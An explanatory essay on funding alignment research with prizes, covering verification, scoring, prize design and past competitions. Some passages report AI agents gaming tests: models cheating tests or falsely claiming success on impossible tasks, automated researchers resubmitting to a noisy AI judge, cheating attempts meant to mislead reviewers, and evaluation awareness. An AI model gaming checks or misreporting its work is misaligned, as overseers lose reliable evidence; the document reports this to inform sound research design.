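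Planting a good flaw in a model takes a lot of work. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* proposes measuring progress in auditing by how well auditors find planted flaws. In the discussion below the proposal, its author estimates that one model with a hidden objective took 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build, and that another of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3 months. At 160 hours a month and $150 an hour, the new model would cost $36,000 to $72,000. Expert checks at $300 each would cost the same for 120 to 240 entries, so planting a flaw saves money only in a fairly large contest.

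It is unclear how much finding planted flaws helps with real ones. One participant in the same discussion points out that simple behavioural tests often expose current models' secret aims because the models are bad at concealing them, but does not expect those tests to work on the systems that matter most. Entrants may also take shortcuts that work only on planted flaws, such as comparing the doctored model with the public model it was built from. A model whose flaw arose during ordinary training may have no clean copy to compare it with. If guesses are free, entrants could have agents submit thousands. The organiser also needs a new puzzle once the answer is public.

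**Expert judgment.** Some important work doesn't fit any of these forms, including describing a new threat or designing oversight for AI systems that do not exist yet. Experts can judge such work, but they often disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety research proposals and discussed their disagreements before revising their scores. The benchmark kept only judgments they held with strong confidence. Even so, estimated agreement on the resulting 92 pairs was 77%, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the human preferences 60% of the time, which is too low to replace a judge. Finished results may be easier to compare than proposals.

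Expert judges could be wrong even when they all agree, and Delaney warns that people will guess what the judges want to hear and work on looking good.

A funder can often replace a target that is hard to judge with an easier one that leaves more out, but some targets only look easy to judge. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that has since closed, once listed several alignment problems as worthy of prizes. One was near-perfect robustness to adversarial images, which are pictures altered to fool a vision model, without a loss of average performance. An organiser could score entries for this on held-out images. Another was to reverse-engineer 100% of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Experts would have to decide what counts as understanding each part of the network, even though the percentage makes the target sound precise.

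### Why valid results may not add up

Even if every winning entry meets its target, the funder may learn less about safety than it expects. Bowkis and colleagues make the most detailed argument for this. They imagine AI agents doing more and more of the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. This research has to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim). They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even when the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

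Researchers can only study proxies for alignment, and deciding how much they can learn from a proxy about the real system is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Work that looks crisp also involves similar judgments. For instance, an agent that runs automated safety tests has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenarios and how to interpret a transcript.

Reviewers will miss some of the resulting mistakes. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages only the errors that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that few humans would make or think to look for, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly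 easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that to change as the tasks get harder to verify. A contest makes this problem worse because judges who choose the most convincing of 1,560 entries select for errors they cannot see, as training does.

In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, however, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

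In the last step, even correct results can mislead. Suppose ten papers each find evidence that a model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading. Anyone who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming before any studies. Each study finds nothing wrong 90% of the time if the model is safe and 30% of the time if it is scheming. But a study relies on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, in which case it finds nothing wrong 90% of the time whether or not the model is scheming. The table gives the chance that the model is scheming after several studies have found nothing wrong.

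| Studies that found nothing | Each study has its own assumption | All studies share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9% |

If the studies share an assumption, the risk never falls below 9%, however many the funder buys. Ten teams could each win a prize fairly, but a funder that treated their results as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 800. The last seven prizes would reduce the risk only from 12% to 9%. A study that tested the shared assumption would be worth more than all seven, but under a fixed price per valid result it would earn the same as one of them.

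Prize entries are especially likely to share assumptions when most entrants use the same few models and read the same papers. A funder could keep a list of the assumptions behind accepted entries and pay extra for results that avoid or test them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, a tool from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They warn that some dependencies will be unknown, and that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Somebody also has to combine the results into an assessment, probably a salaried team.

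### The case for work that can be checked

Carlsmith is more optimistic about how much alignment research people can check. The essay divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they look at whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and what else its explanation predicts. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science. When researchers report that training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways, others can repeat the experiment and test rival explanations. They can also look inside the model and rerun it quickly, and they often need only modest computing budgets. Biologists and neuroscientists make progress with much less access to what they study.

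Carlsmith's second point, that work people can check may improve their ability to check the rest, matters more for prizes. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI helps those people spot them. They could also test whether physicists from other fields can use AI to reproduce new results in string theory that they could not evaluate alone.

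Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, including one in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another tries to find them. A funder could turn this into a contest with a hidden-fact target. The organiser would know where the errors were, so a program could score each reviewing method by how many it found and how many false alarms it raised. The planted errors might be easier to find than real ones, as with planted flaws in models. But a better reviewing method could lower the verification cost of every later contest.

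They also propose condensing a large body of research into a few new results. The score would be how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from those results alone. This is another precise target for a task that normally requires judgment, although a faithful summary of mistaken research would also score well.

Chen and colleagues argue that the danger is smaller for failures that researchers can already measure, because benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a fix works. They accept that this may not extend to open-ended research. One reader in an online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objects more broadly that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, but people can evaluate alignment only with judgment that may be faulty. The reader adds that developers can recover from failed capabilities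 research and try again.

Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. The two sides therefore disagree more about how far checkable work can help with the rest than about which work is checkable. Both describe the leading methods for extending human judgment as unproven. A funder can offer prizes for experiments and for better ways to review them before this disagreement is settled, but it has to avoid treating a collection of winning entries as a safety case.

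### Stopping entrants from gaming the score

Even a clearly defined target can distract researchers from its purpose, as Arcadia Impact found when it studied three runs of its automated researchers. In one run, agents had to teach a model new concepts, and their scores rose steadily. But one agent realised that the score was noisy and submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping for a lucky result.

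A run with an AI judge went much worse. The agents were supposed to collect evidence for an essay, but they soon discovered that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. They kept resubmitting it, and after about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed. When the researchers told them to try something new, the agents made a slightly larger edit and then went back to resubmitting.

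In the best run, the agents had to plant a backdoor that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, after which the score stopped mattering. They then built harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. Arcadia Impact concludes that its best runs are generally those in which the agents do not put the score first. Three tasks are not much evidence. The essay instructions also fixed the conclusion in advance, which may have encouraged the bad behaviour. But the agents behaved in much the same way when the researchers repeated the backdoor and essay runs.

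This is awkward for prize designers, because money gives entrants another reason to optimise for the score. One option is to use the score as a qualifying mark and choose among the qualifiers in some other way, so that a lucky score far above the mark brings no extra advantage. Entrants just below the mark would still have a reason to resubmit, so the organiser should also limit submissions and rescore the qualifiers. Chen and colleagues' study suggests four further defences.

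A target should combine several different benchmarks. When the agents in Chen and colleagues' study optimised for only one, their gains did not generalise. For jailbreaks, the study used three attacks: a string of text added to the request, a role-play and a rewording. It combined the scores with a geometric mean, which favours balanced methods even when no score is zero. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has a higher ordinary average (63%) than a method that closes 50% on each, but a lower geometric mean (43%). The drawback is that a good method can score zero overall if it falls just below the baseline on one noisy test.

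**A prize should hide some tests and their scores.** Entrants who see their scores on a held-out test can optimise for it without seeing its questions. In one of Arcadia Impact's runs, an agent decided that the public score was uninformative and worked directly on the held-out score shown on the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues hid the scores as well as the questions, but used the scores to choose which leading methods to test further, so the Petri audits became the final test. A prize could follow the same pattern, with a public test for practice, a hidden test to choose finalists and a third test, run once, to decide whether to pay.

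A target should include checks for side effects, because a fix for one failure can make another worse. Chen and colleagues' tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following might not reveal that a model had started refusing harmless requests. In their experiments on larger models, they also rejected methods that increased such refusals or made the model more aware that it was being evaluated. Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during tests.

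**Freezing the method before seeing the results** works less well in an open contest than in Chen and colleagues' system, because an entrant can try 150 methods in private and register only the best. To prevent that, the organiser would have to run each frozen method on a model or test that entrants could not have used. A separate agent could also build the method from the entrant's written instructions, and the organiser could score that version. An entry that depended on an undisclosed trick would then probably fail, and judges would have a readable account of the methods that passed.

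These defences held up fairly well in the study. Of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues caught, ten copied a benchmark's format and eight were meant to mislead the reviewer (some attempts fell into more than one category). Neither kind reached the top three on a leaderboard. But entrants competing for $50,000 may try harder to avoid detection than the study's agents, which Chen and colleagues note were not trying hard.

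### A grand prize for solving alignment

A much larger prize could avoid proxies by paying for a solution to alignment as a whole. Entrants could take any route they liked, and the funder would keep its money if nobody succeeded. Delaney floats a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable if a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high certainty that alignment is solved. But Delaney does not think this is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many smaller steps.

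In 2022, a Rethink Priorities researcher spent about 16 hours studying the idea of an alignment prize worth up to $1 billion, separately from the organisation's general review of prizes. The prize would pay for answers to major open questions rather than for solving alignment as a whole. The researcher was mildly excited about the idea, but only if the organisers did it especially well. The main obstacle was finding a question worth the money. The researcher recommended going ahead only with a question that nearly all alignment researchers accept, that the intended entrants like and that a determined sceptic has tried to find flaws in, but found no consensus on which questions were most important. The researcher also doubted that outsiders would invest their time if winning depended on five alignment researchers happening to like their proposal, and preferred engineering problems where a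 solution clearly works or does not.

Experts might never agree that someone had won a grand prize. Neither an entrant nor a critic can prove whether a proposal will work on an AI system that nobody has built. If the critic asks for more detail, the entrant can reply that it depends on the future system. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the field's best-known researchers, could not agree on whether iterated amplification was a promising path to safe AI. In that proposal, people would supervise an AI with help from copies of it, building up to harder tasks in stages. There would be more evidence once advanced systems existed, but by then a mistake could be catastrophic.

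A stricter voting rule rejects more false solutions, but also more real ones. Suppose each of seven judges has an 80% chance of accepting a real solution and a 20% chance of accepting a false one, and their errors are independent. If all seven have to agree, a real solution has only a 21% chance of winning, so a researcher who had one would value a $1 billion prize at about $210 million. If a majority is enough, the chance rises to 97%, but each false solution has a 3% chance of winning. Agents could easily generate 1,000 plausible false solutions, of which the panel would accept about 33. Unanimity would reduce that to about 0.01, but only if the judges did not share blind spots. A panel diverse enough to avoid them would also be less likely to agree, even on a real solution.

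Another idea is to replace the single verdict with a tournament. In each round, a "builder" proposes a way to make advanced AI safe, a "breaker" tries to show that it would fail, and a judge moderates. Each judge sees several rounds, then ranks the builders and the breakers separately. The organiser combines the judges' rankings. Anonymous written exchanges would make it harder for judges to favour famous names and make entering less intimidating for newcomers.

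The tournament's advantages are that judges only have to compare proposals, not decide whether any of them solves alignment, and that breakers are paid to look for flaws. Breakers could use cheap agents too, which would shift some of the checking away from the judges. But the best proposal in a weak field could still be wrong, and a proposal might survive only because its breaker missed the flaw or the judge misunderstood the objection. The rankings could justify modest payments to the best builders and breakers after each round, but a funder could not use them to decide when to release $1 billion.

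## Setting the amount, the timing and the promise to pay

Once a funder has a target, it has to decide how much to offer, when to pay and how to convince entrants that the money will be there. These choices affect each other. For example, a funder that entrants do not trust has to offer a larger prize.

### How large a prize should be

A prize has to be large enough for a capable team to expect to gain by entering. Suppose an entry costs the team *c* to produce and has a chance *q* of winning. The team thinks the funder would actually pay the prize *V* with probability *t*, and it values the reputation from winning at *R*. It should enter if *q*(*tV* + *R*) is at least *c*, which means a prize of at least

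*V* = (*c*/*q* − *R*) ÷ *t*

For example, suppose a team would spend $50,000 on a long agent run, has a 25% chance of winning and values the reputation from winning at $50,000. If it fully trusts the funder to pay, it needs a prize of $150,000 to break even. If it thinks a winner has only a 50% chance of being paid, it needs $300,000.

The most a funder should offer depends on how much the result is worth and whether the prize caused it. Delaney notes that the winning work might have happened anyway. If a result is worth $1 million, but there is a 30% chance that someone would have produced it just as soon without a prize, the funder gains $700,000 on average from a win. It also spends a fixed amount *F* on publicity and judging, even if nobody wins. If the chance that anybody wins is *S*, the funder breaks even at

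*V* = $700,000 − *F*/*S*

With $100,000 in fixed costs and a 50% chance of a winner, the funder's limit is $500,000. Two equally good teams would each have a 25% chance of winning and need a prize of at least $150,000, so any amount between those figures could work. If the chance of a winner is only 20%, the funder's limit falls to $200,000. Each team then has a 10% chance and needs at least $450,000, so no prize would suit both sides. A very hard problem can therefore be a bad candidate for a prize even when solving it would be valuable.

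Funders easily underestimate *F*. An expert quoted by Rethink Priorities warned that the sponsor of a $50,000 prize might budget $75,000 a year when the real cost, including publicity, nominations and administration, could be $500,000 or more. Larger prizes also raise the cost of checking entries, because they attract more of them.

Reputation is the hardest term to estimate, and it may matter more than cash. Rethink Priorities reviewed six studies that compared the two. The results were mixed, but overall the size of the cash award was only weakly related to innovation, and medals tended to be stronger incentives. In English agricultural competitions between 1839 and 1939, one estimate linked each additional medal to 8% more patents, and entrants spent about three times as much on development as the cash awards were worth. Rethink Priorities advises funders to spend on visibility before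 offering a very large sum. Farm machinery is very different from alignment research, and its makers could sell what they built. But when agents are cheap to run, reputation has a further advantage, because it is probably worth more to a researcher with a career in the field than to a stranger submitting hundreds of machine-written entries. It should therefore raise the average quality of the entries judges have to read.

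A new prize has little reputation to attract entrants. In a reply to Delaney, a commenter, Austin, argued that a big pot matters less than people think and that organisers should actively recruit entrants, make entering easy and give fast feedback. Austin thought a blog's book-review contest had attracted better writing than some high-paying essay prizes. Another commenter, Chris Leong, answered that money can help a prize become prestigious.

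### One prize, several prizes or payments along the way

A funder can give all the money to one winner or divide it among several. Rethink Priorities describes a field experiment with 184 participants in which a software contest with a single prize produced more novel work than one that rewarded several contributors. A study of 260 contests on an innovation platform and an online experiment found the same for one-off contests. In a series of contests, however, people who had won nothing in the first winner-takes-all round tried less hard in the next and produced less innovative work. Rethink Priorities therefore suggests a single prize for a one-off contest and several prizes for a series.

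Alignment funders will often depend on the same researchers year after year, which is a reason to offer several prizes instead of one. Graded prizes also limit the damage when judges make mistakes. If there is a single $100,000 prize and the judges confuse the best entry with the second best, the mistake costs the better team $100,000. With prizes of $45,000, $30,000 and $25,000, it costs the team $15,000. However, the funder then has to establish that three entries are sound.

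Small graded prizes are common in this field. AI Alignment Awards, for example, received 118 submissions and gave seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five of $1,000. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, open until May 2027, offers three prizes of up to $20,000, plus follow-on funding, for research on how AI systems treat one another.

Milestone payments divide the money by stage. A team that claims to have found a way to remove deception might collect one payment for showing that it works on a small model, another for a larger model and the last when an outside group reproduces the result. The team gets some cash early, and the funder can stop if the approach fails at any stage. But each stage needs its own target and check. Milestones also commit entrants to a route, which gives up one of the main advantages of a prize, that entrants can choose their own. They suit problems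 where the funder already knows what progress would look like.

### Paying later

Delaney gives three reasons why prizes may suit the new AI philanthropists, and two of them concern timing. If their investments are growing quickly, they can pay out more by waiting, and Delaney thinks this could easily more than double the value of their money. By then, AI could also help judge the entries, saving the time that experts would now spend on grant applications.

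A reader replied that the first argument works only if the funder expects a higher return than the entrants do. Suppose a funder has $1 million and expects it to double in a year. It can offer $1 million today or $2 million in a year. A team that could also double its money would value the two offers equally, so the funder gains nothing by waiting. If the team could earn only 25%, the later prize would be worth $1.6 million to it today. If it was so short of cash that it needed a 150% return to wait a year, the later prize would be worth just $800,000, and the funder would do better to pay now. In general, waiting multiplies the value of the money to an entrant by

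(1 + funder's return) ÷ (1 + entrant's required return)

A former AI company employee who holds the same shares as the funder is close to the first case. An established laboratory with savings may fall into the middle case, and a small nonprofit that has to meet its payroll probably falls into the last. Delaney's multiplier is therefore plausible for some entrants but weakest for independent researchers without savings.

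The returns are also uncertain. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, cites a projection by Alexander Berger, who runs the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public as planned. Stan worries that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies now rises and falls with the value of those companies.

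The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, provides a little evidence on AI judges. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, its manager, Max Harms, says he rated the applications himself and then had Claude rate 93 of them independently. They gave the same rating 73% of the time. But Harms had rejected about three quarters of the applications, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with him slightly more often.

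The disagreements were more informative. Harms and Claude initially disagreed about whether an application was promising in about a fifth of cases. Harms came to agree with Claude on 13% of all applications, persuaded Claude on 4% and overruled it on 3%. The AI second reader evidently caught some mistakes, but using it added about 13 hours to the human reading, much of which Harms spent multitasking. These applications were also proposals, and judging them is different from judging whether a finished result is sound.

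### Entrants who need money first

Model fees for an eight-hour agent run are low enough for almost anyone to compete for a prize. But Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment cost about $18,000, and longer runs could cost more. Prizes for expensive work therefore favor entrants with money as well as ability. A graduate student might be right to think that the chance of winning justifies spending $50,000 on computing, but not have the money.

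Small grants or compute credits before the contest can fix this. In the example with two teams and a 50% chance of a winner, suppose the funder gives each team $20,000 in credits. Each team then has to put up only $30,000 of its own, so the smallest prize that will attract it falls from $150,000 to $70,000. The credits cost the funder $40,000 whether or not anyone wins. The smaller prize saves $80,000 if somebody wins, or $40,000 on average, so the funder's expected cost stays the same. Teams that cannot afford to lose $50,000 will find the new offer much more attractive.

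Credits help even more when entrants doubt that the funder will pay. If a team thinks there is a 50% chance that the funder will pay the winner, the same $20,000 in credits reduces the necessary prize from $300,000 to $140,000. But the funder loses the $40,000 in credits if both teams fail, and it has to choose who receives them.

The Laude Institute's Moonshots programme uses a version of this design on a larger scale. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that a committee picks eight teams to receive $250,000 each, and after six months the teams compete for a $10 million award spread over several years. The seed grants make up $2 million of the $12 million total. Bak-Coleman objects that the scheme runs science like a startup accelerator and favours topics that industry prefers. The scheme is also closer to a staged grant than to a prize, because a committee picks the teams and the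 $10 million funds further work.

Private investors could supply the money instead. Under an impact certificate, an investor pays for a project now in exchange for a share of any later award. For example, an investor might pay $20,000 for half of whatever a project wins, and would lose that money if the project won nothing. The funder then does not have to choose whom to back, but the investor needs to believe that awards will continue.

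### The Corrigibility Research Fund

The same fund is the clearest current test of retroactive prizes in alignment. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) set out a plan to spend at least $200,000 in 2026, roughly half on grants and half on prizes for work done that year. Harms calls an AI corrigible if it aims to keep the people in charge of it able to correct it, including by pointing out its own flaws. The donor Peter McCluskey directed money to the fund after talking to Harms about how few people worked on the topic. Harms is a volunteer, and the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure holds the money and has final approval of every award.

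Harms gave the first $27,000 to six researchers in July 2026. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced another $48,000 at the end of September. The two rounds rewarded about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams, an average of about $3,000 each. Rubi Hudson received a $14,000 award for a way to construct goals that accept updates. Harms hopes to give out more than $60,000 in December.

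Researchers do not have to apply. Harms looks for good work on research forums and elsewhere, and anyone can email suggestions. This avoids some of the overhead of grants, which has grown now that AI makes applications easy to write. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports that the fund's first grant round drew more than 100 applications asking for about $2.5 million in total, and that Harms could support only eight, for $132,000. Harms suspected that some applicants had told an AI agent to find money. A funder that pays up front can therefore receive as much AI-generated text as one that runs an open contest. Searching for finished work limits this problem only as long as the prizes are too small to attract machine-written papers.

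A single judge is quick and inexpensive, but hard to predict. Harms warns that the awards reflect one person's perspective and that researchers should not read much into the exact amounts. Harms also passed over some of the most important thinkers on corrigibility, including Yudkowsky and Christiano, to favour people who were not already established. Favouring newer people is a reasonable use of a small budget, but nobody could have known about this choice beforehand. Publishing the reasons makes the next round somewhat easier to predict.

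Predictability matters because a retroactive prize arrives too late to cause the work it rewards. It can change only what people do next, and only if they expect another round. Suppose a researcher is considering a corrigibility project, sees a 60% chance that the fund will still be giving prizes when it is finished and a 20% chance that it will win $14,000. The prospect is worth

0.6 × 0.2 × $14,000 = $1,680

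That might persuade someone to choose one project over a similar one, but it will not pay for the project. If the researcher was 95% sure of the next round and the award was $50,000, the prospect would be worth $9,500, which is within the $5,000 to $35,000 the fund expects to pay for a typical grant.

Harms understands this and wants the prizes to become "regular, predictable, and large". But *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* says that the fund's long-term existence is not guaranteed, and Harms describes the awards so far as more ad hoc than intended. Harms mentioned the July awards in a comment under the announcement, but did not formally present the winners until the end of September. Another commenter advised publicising awards as they were made, because publicity brings in more applicants.

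Evidence from other sciences suggests that prizes for past work can redirect a field. Rethink Priorities relies heavily on a study of 405 scientific prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. In the five to ten years after an award, prizewinning topics had 40% more publications and 37% more new entrants than comparable topics. Most of those prizes had established names, so a new fund should expect smaller effects. Another study found that scientists working close to a prizewinner received less attention afterwards, which is a reason to spread awards around, as Harms has.

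### Rolling hindsight prizes

If the Corrigibility Research Fund continues, it intends to reward work from earlier years and to let good work win more than once. A reader of Delaney proposed a rolling hindsight prize, a much larger scheme on the same principle. It would reward whoever did most to make things go well in each of ten years. One jury would judge each year's work a year later, another two years later, and so on for ten years. Each jury would award $10 million, which it could split among several projects.

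If ten juries judge each of ten years of work, there will be 100 awards, totaling $1 billion. If the first year of work is 2027, the first award comes in 2028. Annual payments peak at $100 million in 2037, when ten juries meet, and end in 2046.

The main advantage is that verification gets easier with time. If a paper impresses the first jury but fails to replicate two years later, the next eight juries can reward something else. A researcher would gain little by flattering any one jury. Later juries could also use whatever evidence and AI tools existed by then.

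However, the delay makes the prizes worth less to researchers. Each year's work can earn up to $100 million over the following decade. At the time of the work, that is worth about $42 million to someone who discounts money by 20% a year, and about $10 million to someone who requires a 100% annual return. For the second person, the ten juries together provide no more incentive than a single $10 million prize paid immediately.

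The funder gains from the same delay. If its investments earned 20% a year for two decades, a return few funders could count on, it could cover the whole $1 billion by setting aside about $176 million in 2026.

The proposal also requires a jury to decide who made the world go better, which will be difficult even in hindsight. Researchers would have to guess the views of jurors who might not serve for another ten years. The reader who proposed it calls choosing the juries, and getting them to explain what they would count, "the whole game". Jurors with a long public record would be easier to predict.

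Rolling hindsight is less practical for small funds because judging costs don't fall with the size of the awards. A jury of five people meeting for one day costs $6,000 at $150 an hour, so 100 juries cost $600,000, which is negligible beside $1 billion. But for a fund making $10,000 awards, the juries would add 60% to the cost of the prizes. A smaller funder could instead judge each year's work twice, perhaps after one year and after four.

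### Making the promise believable

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX shows why entrants might doubt a promise to pay. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which was financed by the exchange's founders, opened a competition for arguments about the risks of AI. FTX collapsed that November, while people were still working on their entries. Open Philanthropy (2023) described the competition as defunct when it announced its own contest, and hoped that its "much smaller" prizes would encourage people to publish what they had started. The new contest accepted work first published as early as 23 September 2022 (*Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*), so some of the earlier entrants had a second chance, but only because another funder chose to offer one.

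Prize entrants lose more than grantees if their funder fails, because they have spent their own money on the work and have only a promise of payment. Grantees have at least done their work so far with the funder's money.

Escrow reduces the risk that a prize goes unpaid because the funder runs out of money. The funder transfers the whole prize to a separate organisation, which can release it only to a winner or, after the deadline, to a named alternative recipient. The funder should make the transfer early, because courts can sometimes recover gifts that an insolvent donor made shortly before going bankrupt. Delaney recommends holding the money in a reputable vehicle with a very low risk of bankruptcy.

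Escrow conflicts with the argument for paying later, because money in safe assets will not double in a year, and AI shares might have lost value by the time somebody wins. A funder could put the promised amount in safe assets, invest the rest, and use any growth to increase the prize. If it still wants to back a $1 million prize with shares, it could set aside $2 million worth, which would cover the prize even if the shares lost half their value.

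A solvent funder can also decide not to pay. Khan's historical research, as Rethink Priorities summarises it, found that most prizes offered in the 18th and 19th centuries were never awarded, and that judges often made arbitrary decisions in private. Independent judges help if their decision is binding and the funder cannot replace them after seeing the entries. Some researchers also hesitate to take money from AI company employees, and Delaney expects that outside judges and clear criteria would reduce that concern but not remove it.

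Fixed rules protect entrants from having the target changed. The funder should publish the test, the deadline, the tie-break and the treatment of partial success before anyone starts work. If experts judge the entries, the funder can also guarantee an award to the best entry above a stated standard. Fixed rules are risky when verification is difficult, because the funder may discover that a rule rewards bad work and still have to pay. Capping the number of awards limits that loss, and the funder can reserve the right to change the rules for later rounds while honouring them for the current one.

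### Paying one team up front

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded alignment research in a very different way, through a grant to Resolution (formerly Sequent), a nonprofit that plans to use AI to speed up alignment theory and careful experiments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

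Even the conditional third of the money is mostly push funding. It depends on whether Resolution can hire people and use more computing. Resolution doesn't have to prove a theorem or fix a model to receive it. Coefficient Giving bears nearly all the risk that the research fails.

A prize could not easily have funded the same work. Resolution wants to recruit leading researchers at salaries well above nonprofit norms and give them large computing budgets, and few people would leave a job for a share of a possible award. Resolution thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years, so money in 2037 would be a poor incentive. The grant also leaves outsiders less to check, because Coefficient Giving had to assess one organisation, and Resolution's own researchers will discard most of their failed ideas before anyone outside has to read them.

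This arrangement is simple, but it puts most of the money behind one team and one approach. If Coefficient Giving has chosen either wrongly, it could lose more than $100 million, while an unclaimed prize would have cost only the publicity and judging. Resolution plans to give some of the money to outside researchers, but the budget for this is small.

Resolution still has a reason to produce results, because it hopes to raise more money from other funders once it has demonstrated success. The prospect of further funding works much like a retroactive prize, except that the researchers already have money to live on while they work. Future funders would still have to judge whether the research was sound. Coefficient Giving could make that easier by paying for independent checks of Resolution's main results while the work is under way.

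## Prizes judged by experts: what alignment competitions have produced

Between 2017 and 2023, the organisers of five expert-judged competitions on alignment and AI risk paid out about $680,000 in total, compared with the $160 million that Coefficient Giving may end up paying Resolution. The sums were too small and the questions too different to settle whether prizes work. But several organisers wrote candidly about what disappointed them, and researchers still build on some of the winning ideas.

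### What the organisers paid

| Competition | Entries | Paid | Main awards | Paid per entry | Average main award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 (2017) | About 40 | $15,000 | 6 | $375 | $2,500 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 (2018) | 37 | $15,000 | 5 | $405 | $3,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 (2018) | 12 | $10,000 | 2 | $833 | $5,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 (2018) | 10 | $20,000 | 4 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
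| ELK prize (2022) | 197 | $274,000 | 32 | $1,391 | $7,813 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022) | 99 | $55,000 | 11 | $556 | $5,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards (2023) | 118 | $66,000 | 7 | $559 | $8,714 |
| AI Worldviews Contest (2023) | 135 | $225,000 | 6 | $1,667 | $37,500 |
| ALTER's prize (2023) | – | $50,000 offered | – | – | – |
| SafeBench (2025) | – | $250,000 offered | – | – | – |

The totals for the ELK prize and the AI Alignment Awards include honourable mentions of $1,000, which the last column leaves out. Across the five competitions with full figures, the organisers paid about $1,050 per entry, and about one entry in nine won a main award.

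The contest with the lowest price per entry was not necessarily the best value, because an entry could be a short blog post or a 67-page paper. The figures also leave out the judges' time. At $300 per entry, the cost assumed in earlier calculations, judging the 99 entries to the AI Alignment Prize would have added about $30,000 to the $60,000 in awards. No organiser gave grants to a similar group of researchers, so nobody can tell whether the same money would have achieved more as push funding.

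### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the first of these competitions on LessWrong, an online forum, with money from Paul Christiano. They asked for openly published technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment. *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) reports that the first round went so well that the organizers tripled the planned $5,000. LessWrong's summary of the prize puts the total for all four rounds at $50,000, but the awards add up to $60,000.

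After the first round, the organisers doubled the guaranteed prize pool to $10,000, but entries fell from about 40 to 10. When the third round drew only 12 participants, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) guessed that people had not had enough time and kept the fourth open until the end of the year. The extra time did not help, and they closed the prize in early 2019.

Four of the ten entries in the last round won money. One reader argued that the decline in entries should in theory have corrected itself, because a smaller field gives each entrant a better chance, and asked why the organisers didn't carry on for longer. Slepnev replied that the early rounds had benefited from novelty, that the prize offered too little money and prestige, and that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Slepnev also doubted that ten times the money would help, expecting it to attract mostly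 bad entries. The main burden was the organisers' time, and they did not enjoy running a project that wasn't growing.

Some readers said the winners had put them off. The winning entries looked polished, and many came from professionals. In the first two rounds, $25,000 of the $30,000 went to people at research organisations. Over all four rounds, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner won eight of the 17 awards and $38,000 of the $60,000, including one prize Garrabrant shared.

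That shared prize went to Garrabrant and Abram Demski for a series of posts on embedded agency. Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent as separate from the world, like someone playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant described what goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it reasons about, and so is too small to hold a complete model of it. They also published the work as a paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019), which cites three posts that Garrabrant had entered in earlier rounds. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that such failures occur in variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter had shared a first prize in the second round.

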